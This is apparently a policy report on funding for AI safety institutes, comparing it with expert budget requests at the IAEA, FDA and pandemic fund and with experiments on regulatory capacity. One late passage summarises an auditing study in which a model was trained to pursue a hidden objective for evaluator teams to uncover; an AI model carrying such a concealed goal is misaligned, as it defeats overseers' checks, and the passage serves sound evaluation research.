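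By then the White House had its own programme for AI in science, the Genesis Mission. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion for this work, nearly twice the cost of the NAIRR, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). But the money would come from the existing budgets of the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while federal research funding as a whole was due to fall in 2027, and it would pay for research awards and datasets as well as facilities. Kovac does not mention the NAIRR, and an academic who wants to test a model's safeguards is not guaranteed access to anything the pledge buys.

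### The $32 billion target

The most ambitious American request was for AI research in general, including compute. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel Congress created in 2018, recommended in its final report of March 2021 that non-defence spending on AI research double every year, from $2 billion in fiscal 2022 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026.

Spending fell behind the commission's schedule in the first year. Non-defence agencies devoted about $1.7 billion to AI research in fiscal 2022, according to Stanford University's AI Index, and requested about $1.8 billion for 2023, less than half of the $4 billion scheduled. Even if the government spent all of the $5 billion announced in 2026 in a single year, on top of the 2022 level, the total would be about a fifth of the target.

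When a schedule doubles spending every year, each missed year makes it much harder to catch up. After 2022 the government needed to increase its spending almost 19-fold in four years. In May 2024 four senators, led by the majority leader Chuck Schumer, endorsed the $32 billion but dropped the deadline, asking Congress to reach it as soon as possible. The request therefore counts as postponed even among its supporters.

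### How much compute reaches safety testing

When AISI opened in November 2023, the UK government said in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would have "priority access" to the AI Research Resource. In its 2025 roadmap, the government promised AISI a dedicated share to use as it sees fit for evaluations, attempts to break safeguards and other research on serious risks, but did not say how large the share would be. techUK welcomed the new allocation system but said that "more detail is needed".

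AISI's website has advertised priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute through the AI Research Resource and the exascale programme. That figure is close to the total of the £300 million that the government kept in 2024 and the £1.3 billion that it shelved, so most of it had no funding for about a year. The figure is also the cost of machines that AISI would share with the rest of British science, so it does not show how many hours of computing time AISI gets.

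Those hours are scarce. Running nonstop, Isambard-AI's 5,444 chips would supply about 48 million chip-hours a year. Start-ups alone applied for more than 67 million in three months, according to *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) by Sovereign AI, the government unit that backs British AI companies and has its own dedicated share. Academics and businesses can bid for up to 1.4 million hours per project under UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, whose priorities include nuclear fusion and medical research but not safety testing. The science department decides who gets time on the machine, according to ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI*. So AISI's guarantee is valuable only if ministers protect it when users whose work has more obvious economic benefits complain.

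A safety body may not need a large share of public computing power. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the Institute for Progress's 8 per cent compute allowance for an equipped CAISI would buy about 2.3 million hours a year, or 5 per cent of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. Reserving the same amount for AISI would take little from other users, but training large models to study how they fail could require several times more.

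CAISI has no comparable guarantee, and neither body appears to publish how much computing it uses or how much of it AI companies provide for free. Company contributions can be large. OpenAI and Anthropic offered the British biosecurity initiative model credits worth up to £200 million, though the credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. They also leave the project reliant on two of the firms whose models most need testing for biological risks.

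More public compute would only partly reduce this dependence. AISI can run a model on Isambard-AI only if it has the model's files, which developers of closed models normally keep to themselves. Extra chips in Bristol would not have given AISI access to Anthropic's latest model when the company reportedly withheld it from AISI in 2026. AISI and CAISI therefore need compute mainly to test open models and do research, and agreements or legal powers to test closed ones.

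### Why Britain bought more than America

Both governments accepted their advisers' case for public compute, but began with a small part of the compute requested and left the larger purchases to their successors. Supporters in both countries mostly cited the benefits to science and the economy, and treated safety as one use among many.

Britain restored most of the £1.3 billion within a year of shelving it, while Congress had still not funded the NAIRR at anything like the level the task force requested three years after its report. Cost does not explain the difference. The British package of up to £2 billion over five years is about five times as large a share of total government spending as the American request.

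As with AISI, British ministers could revive the project without winning over a legislature. Reeves had also changed the government's borrowing rules in October 2024 to leave more room for investment. Edinburgh had an empty building, and its university and the Scottish government could lobby for the supercomputer. The BBC quotes a Scottish minister calling the cancellation "bad news". The NAIRR's future users are scattered across the United States, as are CAISI's supporters. Donated credits may also have made it easier for Congress to wait, since American researchers already had some computing power to use.

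Any of these differences could explain what happened, and two cases cannot show which of them mattered. Several may have been necessary together, or the decisive factor may have been something simpler, such as Kyle's embarrassment at cancelling a machine that everyone thought existed. To find out, researchers would need to compare countries that share some of these features and lack others. Canada is a useful start, because its government controls spending as Britain's does. Its 2024 budget promised C$2 billion for AI compute with no half-finished project to rescue, which counts against the idea that Edinburgh's building was essential. The same budget gave Canada's AI safety institute C$50 million, one fortieth as much.

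## Older safety bodies whose experts asked for more

The oldest AI safety bodies are three years old, so it is too early to know how they would fare after a decade with less than their advisers wanted. Nuclear inspection, drug regulation and pandemic preparedness have longer records. In each field, an expert panel published a funding figure, and enough time has passed to compare it with the money that followed.

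### Doubling the atomic energy agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites in about 180 countries to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons, work known as safeguards. It also promotes reactor safety and helps poorer countries use nuclear technology in medicine and farming. In 2007 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked an independent commission led by Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, what the agency would need by 2020.

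In IAEA's *Reinforcing the Global Nuclear Order for Peace and Prosperity* (2008), the commission proposed making the regular budget, which member states fund through compulsory dues, "perhaps twice as large". It thought the budget might have to grow by about €50 million a year in real terms for several years. It also wanted €80 million immediately, mainly to repair the laboratory that analyses inspectors' samples and to equip an emergency centre.

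Its best argument was that its workload had grown much faster than its budget. Between 1984 and 2007 the nuclear material under safeguards grew from 1,090 to 11,874 "significant quantities", a unit equal to 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The budget barely grew in real terms over roughly the same period, and the safeguards budget was no larger than that of the Vienna police. Half the senior inspectors were also due to retire within five years.

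The figures were less well supported, because the commission left the exact sum to a later review and took the €80 million from ElBaradei's own background paper. The commission's 18 members included the head of Areva, a French nuclear company that stood to gain from the expansion of nuclear power the commission expected.

Space War's *UN nuclear body needs double budget by 2020* gives the starting budget as €283 million. The table adjusts later budgets for Austrian inflation, since the agency spends much of its money in Vienna. Austrian consumer prices rose by roughly 14 per cent from 2008 to 2016, 23 per cent to 2020 and 57 per cent to 2025. The 2020 budget figure is an estimate that assumes steady growth between the 2016 and 2025 budgets.

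| Year | Regular budget (€ million) | In 2008 prices (€ million) | Change from 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 283 | 283 | — |
| 2016 | 359 | 314 | +11% |
| 2020 (estimate) | 394 | 321 | +14% |
| 2025 | 442 | 281 | −1% |
| The commission's target for 2020 | 694 | 566 | +100% |

By the deadline, member states had closed about a seventh of the gap. Austrian inflation in 2022 and 2023 then erased that gain in real terms. Adjusted for average euro-area inflation, which was lower, the agency's 2025 budget is about 11 per cent above the 2008 level. By either measure, the budget is still far closer to its 2008 level than to the target.

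The commission counted 439 nuclear power plants in 2008 and foresaw many more, but the Fukushima accident of 2011 ended many plans. By mid-2023 the world had 407 reactors, according to an industry survey cited in *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy “Boom”* (Findlay, 2025). Part of the expected work therefore never came, but other work grew. Inspections in Iran cost €3.1 million in 2009 and €12.5 million in 2014. The commission was right that demand would rise but partly wrong about why, and a member state that doubted its forecast of a nuclear revival had good reason.

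### Why member states prefer zero real growth

In most years since 1985, the agency's members have let its budget rise only with inflation, a policy called zero real growth. Findlay (2016), in *What Price Nuclear Governance?*, traces the policy to Western governments that wanted to curb spending across the United Nations system. Its main defenders are the Geneva Group, 17 large contributors that coordinate their positions. They argue that the agency must become more efficient before it deserves more money, and Findlay thinks their argument has some merit.

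The policy also lets a government that pays dues to a dozen bodies, sometimes from the budgets of competing ministries, apply one rule to all of them instead of judging each on its merits. If it made an exception for nuclear inspectors, the health and food agencies would ask for one too.

The agency made its requests easier to refuse. ElBaradei made large requests with little supporting evidence, and Findlay calls those made during the financial crisis "tone deaf". Ten member states sent a letter protesting the 2010–11 request. The record below shows how ElBaradei's successors adapted.

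| Budget | Requested increase | Approved increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22% | 2.8% for 2008, all for inflation |
| 2010 | 11% | 5.4%, half of it for inflation |
| 2011 | 11% | 3%, a third of it for inflation |
| 2012 | Just over 5% | 2.1%, about half of it for inflation |
| 2016 | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| 2026 | Inflation only, 3.8% | None |

By 2016 the agency had stopped asking for what the commission said it needed, so it was granted a very high share of what it did ask for. The same effect could distort counts of how often governments meet requests from AI safety bodies, because a body that has learned to ask for little will look well funded.

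The IAEA's member states refused to raise its 2026 budget even for inflation. *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) puts the resulting cut at €51 million over two years. In May, the EU (2026) told the agency's budget committee that such budgets "entail real cuts" and could not continue without harming the agency's work, then said it would support the draft 2027 budget "in the spirit of consensus".

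### Voluntary money and its limits

Member states that refuse to raise the IAEA's regular budget often give it money separately for work they care about. In 2008 voluntary contributions paid for 90 per cent of its nuclear security programme, 30 per cent of its nuclear safety work and 15 per cent of verification, according to ElBaradei in World Nuclear News' *'Bold agenda' for future of the IAEA*.

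This money filled part of the gap, especially for equipment. The agency opened a new laboratory for environmental samples in 2011 and another for nuclear material in 2013, on time and within budget. The commission's request for one-off funding was therefore met much more fully than its request for a permanent increase. Britain similarly found it easier to promise a supercomputer than to raise AISI's yearly budget.

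The IAEA's policy is not to use voluntary contributions for inspectors' salaries, according to WTTL's *Antiproliferation GAO Report Highlights Funding Pressures at IAEA*, so donors can pay for cameras but not for the inspectors who check them. Donors did not always cover equipment either. In 2016 the agency needed €7 million to replace more than 200 old surveillance cameras and had no funding for it.

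The agency's totals can overstate its funding. It lists "total resources" of €759 million for 2026, but €188 million of that, about a quarter, is for activities that had no funding when the agency published the budget. An AI safety body would make the same mistake if it counted credits it only hoped to get from companies.

Compulsory dues are not fully reliable either. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (Carlson and Tilemann, 2026) reports that the United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the regular budget and have increasingly paid late. In June 2026 the director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. A member loses its vote only after falling more than two years behind. The agency has proposed a cash reserve that would cover one month of the regular budget,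 but the dues of the United States and China cover more than five months.

The shortage has not stopped the agency from doing its central job. In 2022 it reached formal conclusions about nuclear material in 188 countries. But nobody can say how much more a better-funded agency would have detected, and Findlay reports long-term damage to equipment, staffing and management systems.

### What Congress gave the drug regulator

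The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines and oversees the safety of most food. In December 2006 its commissioner asked the FDA's Science Board to review whether the agency's science was good enough. A subcommittee of 33 experts was told to consider scientific gaps but not money, and concluded that it could not separate the two. The Science Board's report, *FDA Science and Mission at Risk* (2007), found that the agency could not fulfil its mission because its scientific base had eroded.

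FDA inspectors wrote reports by hand, the agency inspected food plants at most once a decade, and two people worked full-time on pet food, according to CIDRAP News' *Report says stingy funding has put FDA in crisis* (2007). That spring, pet food containing an industrial chemical from China had killed animals across the United States.

Four members of the House then asked the experts how much money the FDA needed. The experts' reply, the FDA Science Board's *FDA Science and Mission at Risk* (2008), recommended raising the agency's public funding from $1.5 billion in fiscal 2008 to $3.7 billion in 2013, excluding rent and industry fees. The extra $2.2 billion included $800 million for drug safety and new biology, $755 million for food and $450 million for computer systems. The experts had no access to the FDA's internal estimates, because the agency has to support the President's budget in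 public. They relied on published figures and their own experience, which included running the drug company Merck.

Congress nearly kept up with the experts' request at first. The middle column below shows roughly how the FDA's appropriations compared with their 2008 level. These figures include changes in rent, so they are not exactly comparable with the request.

| Fiscal year | Increase over 2008 requested ($ million) | Increase provided ($ million, approximate) | Share provided |
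|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 375 | 340 | 90% |
| 2010 | 825 | 650 | 80% |
| 2011 | 1,285 | 750 | 60% |
| 2012 | 1,745 | 800 | 45% |
| 2013 | 2,205 | 680 | 30% |

The early increases followed another scandal. In early 2008 the FDA linked contaminated heparin, a blood thinner made with ingredients from China, to deaths in the United States. The agency had never inspected the Chinese plant. In June the Bush administration added $275 million to its request for the FDA. The agency recruited about 1,300 scientists and other specialists that year and opened its first offices in China, so it could evidently spend new money quickly.

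After 2010 attention moved to the federal deficit, and in 2013 automatic spending cuts reduced the FDA's appropriation. Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts this pattern of a sharp rise followed by a plateau. The appropriation was still about 40 per cent larger in 2013 than in 2008, but the FDA and the White House budget office accepted that the agency's costs rose by 5.8 per cent a year. At that rate, the larger appropriation bought only 5 per cent more.

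The Food Safety Modernization Act, signed in January 2011, also required more frequent inspections by the FDA and set a goal of 5,000 field staff by 2014, but did not provide the money. *Agency Deficiencies Focus of Newly Proposed Scientific Subcommittee* (Gaffney, 2012) reported that, five years after the original warning, the Science Board was due to consider a new subcommittee to revisit the same problems. By fiscal 2024 the FDA's appropriation had reached about $3.5 billion including rent, still below the experts' figure for 2013.

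### Industry fees since 1992

The FDA also collects fees from industry, which the Science Board's experts left out of their request. In the 1980s the agency often took more than two years to review a new drug, and both companies and AIDS patients wanted faster decisions. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began to pay for reviews and the FDA agreed to meet deadlines. A company that submits a new drug with clinical data now pays more than $4 million. Congress later added fees for medical devices, generic drugs and tobacco, among others. Fees provided about a quarter of the FDA's money in 2008 and provide nearly half today.

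To stop fees from replacing public money, the 1992 law lets the FDA collect fees only if Congress keeps its own funding for the work above a set minimum. The fees paid for hundreds more reviewers, and decisions came much faster.

Critics object that the fees make the FDA depend on the companies it regulates. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with industry over how much companies will pay and what they will get for it. If the talks failed, the agency would have to lay off reviewers. Industry has used this leverage to ask for faster reviews, and for the first ten years the FDA could not spend drug fees on monitoring medicines already on sale. Researchers have since tested whether drugs approved just before a deadline turned out to be less safe.

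The FDA's defenders reply that a company pays the same fee whether the agency approves or rejects its drug, so no reviewer earns money by approving one. This is a good answer to the charge of bribery, but not to the concern that fees affect the agency's priorities, since companies pay for work they want done. By 2007 drug review had fee income and deadlines, while food inspection, which no company was paying to speed up, had fallen to one visit in ten years. The House voted in 2009 for a yearly fee on food plants, but Congress left it out of the final law.

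Fees also give legislators an excuse to hold back public money. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2008), advocates feared in February 2008 that Congress would tell the FDA to do more with what it had, while policymakers were already calling for new fees on imports.

### $15 billion a year for pandemics

In January 2021, a year into the Covid-19 pandemic, the G20 group of large economies set up a panel to work out how to fund preparations for the next one. Its chairs were Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, Tharman Shanmugaratnam and Lawrence Summers, all former finance ministers. The panel's report, *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (2021), asked for at least $15 billion a year in new international funding for five years. Of this, $10 billion a year would go through a new fund and the rest to existing bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO).

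The money would pay for disease surveillance, laboratories, health workers and the capacity to make vaccines quickly. The panel called the sum a minimum and compared it with the trillions Covid had cost. It also expected voluntary aid to be unreliable, so it proposed that countries contribute shares agreed in advance.

Governments created the fund without the shares the panel wanted, so it depends on voluntary pledges. It opened in 2022 as the Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank. By the end of 2024 it had raised about $2 billion and had pledges of nearly $1 billion more, most of which came from the United States and depended on Congress. If that $3 billion covers four years, it comes to $750 million a year, 7.5 per cent of what the panel wanted for the fund and 5 per cent of the whole request. In its first round the fund received applications for more than $2.5 billion and awarded $338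 million.

The fund's supporters point out that its grants attract several times their value from other lenders and from the recipient governments. Some of that money is new, but some would have gone to health projects anyway. Some also comes as World Bank loans that poor countries have to repay, whereas the panel had grants in mind.

Covid produced one lasting change in WHO's compulsory funding. Its members agreed in 2022 to raise their dues in stages until they cover half of its core budget, and they approved increases of 20 per cent in both 2023 and 2025. But the United States, the largest contributor, left in January 2026, which took away much of the benefit.

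### Disasters, fees and the number of payers

The three panels got about 14, 30 and 5 per cent of the increases they asked for. These figures depend partly on how much each panel requested, so they give only a rough ranking.

A recent disaster is not enough to get experts what they ask for. Covid was by far the worst of the disasters involved, yet the pandemic panel got the smallest share of what it asked for. Contaminated pet food and heparin did much less harm but were followed by a real increase within a year. Those scandals involved one agency and had an obvious remedy, more inspections, whereas after Covid dozens of governments had to agree on who should pay.

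The number of payers seems to matter more. Congress alone could raise the FDA's budget, and it would get the blame if Americans died from bad medicine. A country that gives nothing to the Pandemic Fund is still safer when its neighbours detect an outbreak early, so each government has a reason to let others pay. The IAEA falls in between. Its dues are compulsory, but its members have to agree on the total, so the most reluctant large contributors have great influence.

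Industry fees gave the FDA the steadiest growth of all, but only for the work that the companies paying them valued. If Congress had counted those fees towards the Science Board's target, it could have claimed a much better result even if the FDA had hired no more food inspectors.

CAISI and AISI each answer to one national government, so in this respect they resemble the FDA more than the other two bodies. But one legislature can neglect a small body as easily as 180 governments can, as CAISI's flat $10 million in funding shows. An international AI inspectorate funded by dues from member states would be closer to the IAEA. Its founding budget would be especially important, because its members might soon limit increases to inflation.

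### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

User fees work for drugs because companies cannot sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it. A delay of several months costs them far more than the fee, so they gain from a well-staffed regulator. AI developers do not need approval from any of the three AI bodies, even the AI Office, before release. A fee for any of these bodies would be closer to a tax than to payment for a service, and the industry would have less reason to support it.

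A poorly designed review requirement could reverse the incentive to fund reviewers. A drug company has to wait when its review runs late, so it has a reason to pay for more reviewers. The November 2026 bill would let AI developers release a model once reviewers miss their deadline, so a developer would gain from the delay and have no commercial reason to pay for more reviewers.

The IAEA has a stronger legal position than the two national institutes, since most of the countries it inspects have accepted inspections by treaty and its members have to pay their dues. Even so, NPEC's *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT* notes that it is hard to define what safeguards the obligation requires. The AI Office's right to "adequate resources" is no more precise. Legal powers also fail if inspectors cannot get in, as happened when the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 forced them to leave.

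Nuclear inspectors can measure their workload in kilograms of plutonium, and the 2008 commission could show that the total had grown tenfold while funding had not. AI safety bodies have no comparable measure, because one new model can need more testing than the previous ten. In 2025 Findlay declined to estimate what nuclear safeguards would cost over the coming decades and noted that the IAEA's own staff could not do so either. AI safety bodies have to make such estimates with far less experience.

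AI safety bodies also have much less time. A nuclear power station takes years to build, which gives the IAEA notice of new work, and the FDA's experts could reasonably spread their request over five budgets. Frontier AI developers release new models every few months. If a government takes five years to meet a third of a request, as Congress did with the FDA, the tasks the experts costed may no longer matter. This is a reason to make smaller requests and revise them every year, but the IAEA's experience shows that a body that asks for a modest increase each year soon learns to request only what it expects to get.

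## Experiments on what extra regulatory capacity does

People who argue for giving a safety body more money assume that it will then oversee companies better. The budget histories of the IAEA and the FDA cannot show whether this is true, because nobody can see what either agency would have caught with more staff. A better test is to change one resource and keep everything else the same. Researchers have done this with factory inspections in India, and have come close with patent examiners and drug reviewers in the United States.

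### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The regulator was short of staff. In 2008 it visited the average plant in the study about 1.2 times, and it visited roughly two fifths of the plants less often than its rules prescribed. From August 2009 the researchers roughly doubled the inspection rate at 480 plants chosen at random and left another 480 on the normal schedule. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a plant was in.

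At the end of the experiment, a survey team measured each plant's pollution. Duflo and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (2018) gives the share of readings below the legal limit and below several multiples of it.

| Pollution reading | Share without extra inspections | Change with extra inspections (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the legal limit | 61.4% | +3.7 | 2.1 |
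| Below twice the limit | 81.3% | +1.4 | 1.9 |
| Below five times the limit | 92.8% | +0.3 | 1.3 |
| Below ten times the limit | 97.5% | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Doubling the inspections moved about one reading in 27 from above the limit to below it. This result is only weakly significant (if the extra inspections had no effect, a result this large would still appear nearly a tenth of the time). Some plants that would have been just over the limit ended up just under it, but the worst readings did not change, so total pollution hardly fell. The regulator also sent some plants a letter reminding them of their legal limits, which had no significant effect.

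The inspectors did find more violations. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that many more plants in the group with extra visits had readings above the limit or above twice the limit. But the number of plants caught at five or ten times the limit was the same in both groups. The regulator rarely penalised anyone except these extreme polluters, whom it could shut down, so an ordinary plant could expect no penalty even if an inspector came every day. Most plants already had equipment that would have cut their pollution, but the extra visits gave few of them a reason to run it.

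The regulator already knew where most of the extreme polluters were. Under its own schedule, half the plants received less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. The supplement compares the regulator's inspections with survey readings it had never seen. In the year after the experiment, plants with readings at least five times the limit received about 0.7 more inspections than plants that complied, compared with an average of 1.4. The regulator's own recent measurements did not account for the difference, so its officials evidently knew something about these plants that was not in the files.

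Duflo and colleagues built a model of the regulator's and plants' behavior to estimate what the extra visits would have achieved if officials had chosen the targets. In the simulation, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate depends on the model as well as on the experiment. Officials who choose which plants to visit can also take bribes to stay away. The results suggest that in Gujarat the benefit of officials' knowledge outweighed any harm from corruption, but this may not be true elsewhere.

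Their knowledge was not good in absolute terms either, because a couple of half-hour visits cannot show what a factory emits in a year. In a parallel experiment, published in 2013, the same researchers changed how some of these plants were audited. Plants normally chose and paid their own private auditors. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. The 3.7-point gain in the table applies to plants without these stricter audits. For plants with them, the estimated effect of extra inspections was close to zero, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that honest audits can replace inspectors.

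About 18 per cent of the plants are missing from the final survey, mostly because they closed, but the losses were similar in both groups. The unusual penalty system is a bigger reason for caution. Random inspections might have worked much better in a country that imposed moderate fines on every plant over the limit.

### Less time for each patent

A US patent examiner has to search earlier patents and publications to decide whether an invention is new and not obvious. The average examination takes 19 hours, according to Frakes and Wasserman, two American law professors. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to reject it is expected to grant it.

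Each promotion cuts the hours a patent examiner gets for an application by roughly 10 to 15 per cent, until an examiner at the top of the scale has about half as long as one at the bottom. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used this rule as a natural experiment, comparing individual examiners' decisions before and after each of a series of promotions. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality.

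The effect appears to be large. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that, in the pair's data on 1.4 million applications, examiners at grade GS-14 had a grant rate 29 per cent higher than those at GS-7. If the junior examiners granted 60 applications out of 100, the senior ones would grant about 77. The professors also estimated that doubling the time for everyone would lower the office's grant rate by 19 percentage points. Nobody has tried this, so they projected the figure from the effect of smaller changes.

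Experience could also explain the result. Written Description (2014), a blog on patent scholarship, points out that Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat had already found that more experienced examiners grant more patents, apparently not just because stricter examiners leave. Following the same examiner through promotions helps separate the effect of experience from that of allotted hours, because experience builds gradually while the hours fall on the day of the promotion. But a promotion also brings higher status and, in the upper grades, less need for a supervisor's approval, so the study is less conclusive than one that assigned hours at random.

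It is also hard to know how many of the extra patents were mistakes. The paper assumes that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, but more time could also let an examiner find more poor reasons to reject a good application. The low quality of the extra patents makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

Even if giving patent examiners more time prevents mistakes, it may not be worth the cost. In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001), Lemley argued that most patents never matter commercially, so it is cheaper to let the courts examine the few that do. Frakes and Wasserman later redid his calculation with their own estimates and concluded that longer examinations would save more in legal costs than they would add in salaries. Their 2023 proposal for The Hamilton Project, a policy programme, would give examiners more time, particularly in the higher grades. It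 would also limit repeat applications, which would free up some of that time without hiring.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The FDA's review deadlines, which came with its user fees, may lead reviewers to rush. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) tested whether the deadlines affected drug safety. It found that approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline, then compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with those approved at other times.

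| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stops selling at least one dosage form | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because few drugs are withdrawn. If 2 in every 100 drugs approved at other times later left the market for safety reasons, the central estimate would imply about 10 in 100 for those approved just before a deadline, with an interval from 3 to 36. The result for dosage forms is more precise but is weaker evidence about safety, since a company may stop selling a tablet for commercial reasons.

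The FDA did not accept the findings. In a letter to the same journal that July, three of its staff, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, disputed the study's data. Carpenter and his co-authors defended their conclusion. In 2012, he and a different group of colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. The link is therefore better supported than the figure of 5.5, and any budget submission that cites the figure should mention the dispute.

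Nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random, and harder cases may take longer and so reach the deadline more often. But the comparison group includes drugs approved after their deadlines, many of which were presumably hard cases too. Another possibility is that reviewers with doubts stopped asking questions as the deadline approached.

If the deadlines caused the safety problems, they did so at an agency that had just used its new fees to hire more reviewers.

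### Three ways to spend the same hours

These results suggest that a request for "more capacity" is too vague, because staff, time per case and the freedom to choose cases have different effects. Suppose an AI safety body spends 12,000 hours a year testing 30 models, or 400 hours on each, and a government then pays for another 6,000 hours. The body could spend them in at least three ways (all the figures are invented):

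| Use of the extra 6,000 hours | Models tested | Hours per model |
|---|---|---|
| Test more models | 45 | 400 |
| Test every model for longer | 30 | 600 |
| Concentrate on the six most worrying models | 30 | 1,400 for six, 400 for the rest |

All three options cost the same, so they would look identical in a budget table. The Gujarat experiment, which resembles the top row, spread extra visits across plants regardless of risk and found little benefit. The patent study supports the middle row, at least where examiners are so rushed that they grant whatever they cannot reject in time. The Gujarat simulation supports the bottom row, if the body can tell which six models to worry about.

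A government can also undo the benefit of one resource by restricting another. If it pays for more evaluators but adds models to their list at the same rate, the time spent on each model stays the same. If it lets companies decide which models to submit, evaluators may spend the extra hours on the safest models.

### What this could mean for AI models

No published experiment appears to have varied an AI safety body's staff, time or choice of targets. Applying these findings to pre-release tests of AI models is therefore an inference, and it depends as much on the differences between the fields as on the similarities.

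More staff would probably help an AI safety body more than extra inspections helped in Gujarat, at least until the body has tested every frontier model. The Gujarat regulator already knew who most of its worst polluters were, whereas the first serious test of a new model can reveal an ability that even its developer had missed. But the regulator could close a factory, while AISI and CAISI cannot keep a model off the market. If inspections backed by the threat of closure barely changed what ordinary plants did, tests backed by no penalty may change little at a company that doesn't want to cooperate.

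The case for more time is strongest when a model goes on sale by default once the reviewers' time runs out, as it would under the American bill of November 2026. That default is closer to patent examination, which presumes in favour of the applicant, than to drug review, though hurried approvals seem to have caused trouble even there. Hiring cannot fully make up for a short deadline, because evaluators need time to notice something odd in the results and design another test. A longer deadline would cost the government almost nothing, but developers would bear the cost of the delay and could fairly ask for evidence that the extra weeks help evaluators find real dangers.

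Of the resources a regulator needs, freedom to choose targets is the hardest to buy. Even with a bigger budget, AISI and CAISI would still depend on companies' consent, whereas the AI Office can now choose for itself. Because there are so few frontier models, choosing which abilities to test and whether to retest a model after an update may matter more than choosing which company to test. AI evaluators also have much less experience to guide them than inspectors who have visited the same factories for years. It would be sensible for them to pick a small share of tests at random, because they could miss problems if they tested only where they expected trouble.

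AI safety bodies could test some of this themselves by hiding a known fault in several copies of a model, giving teams of evaluators different numbers of days to find it, and counting how many succeed. In a similar exercise in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to uncover it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. With just four teams, skill or luck could explain the difference, and the exercise varied access instead of staff or time. A larger version that varied only the number of days would show a finance ministry roughly what an extra week of testing finds.

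## What happened where AI safety bodies were short of capacity

In 2026 a run of powerful models and security incidents tested all three AI safety bodies with the staff and money they already had. When a body would have got the same result with everything experts wanted for it, the likelier cause is a missing legal power or a political decision.

The answers involve some guesswork. No AI safety body has had a budget that matched a published expert estimate of its needs, so the underfunded bodies can't be compared with a fully funded one. The episodes are few and all fall within about eight months. Many of the people who described them also want these bodies to grow. The Institute for Progress included its account of the spring of 2026 in its case for giving CAISI $84 million, and Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety work. Their facts may well be right, but they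 have less reason to write about cases where a small body coped.

### The American response to Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Mythos, released in spring 2026, was much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks without human help. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House hastily set up a task force of several agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after the release, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids, hospitals and water systems, still had no access to the model.

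The institute blames a lack of expert staff in government, but CISA's 2026 budget was about $2.6 billion, 260 times CAISI's. The budget figure comes from MeriTalk's report that the Senate's proposal for 2027 would give CISA about $2.68 billion, $77 million more than in 2026. Even with a larger budget, CISA would have had no legal right to see Mythos, and its access would still have depended on what Anthropic offered and what the administration arranged.

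More money for CAISI might also have helped other agencies. The institute's version of a fully equipped centre includes staff to share findings with them. Those staff could have briefed CISA even if CISA never got the model, and they might have made the task force less improvised. But the institute also says the government had received more than a year of warnings that models were approaching this level. A bigger CAISI would have given officials a better-informed warning, but they had mostly ignored the earlier ones.

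CAISI also had little part in the decisions that followed. The administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, formally made the decision on the Anthropic models, but Transformer describes the real process as a contest for influence among people close to the president. They included his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, his former AI adviser, David Sacks, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

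CAISI seems to have done its job. Its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, and his staff appear to have tested it days before it went offline. So the centre had enough staff for at least one urgent evaluation, but the decision-makers apparently paid little attention to the result. The evaluation is not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was thorough enough to deserve more attention.

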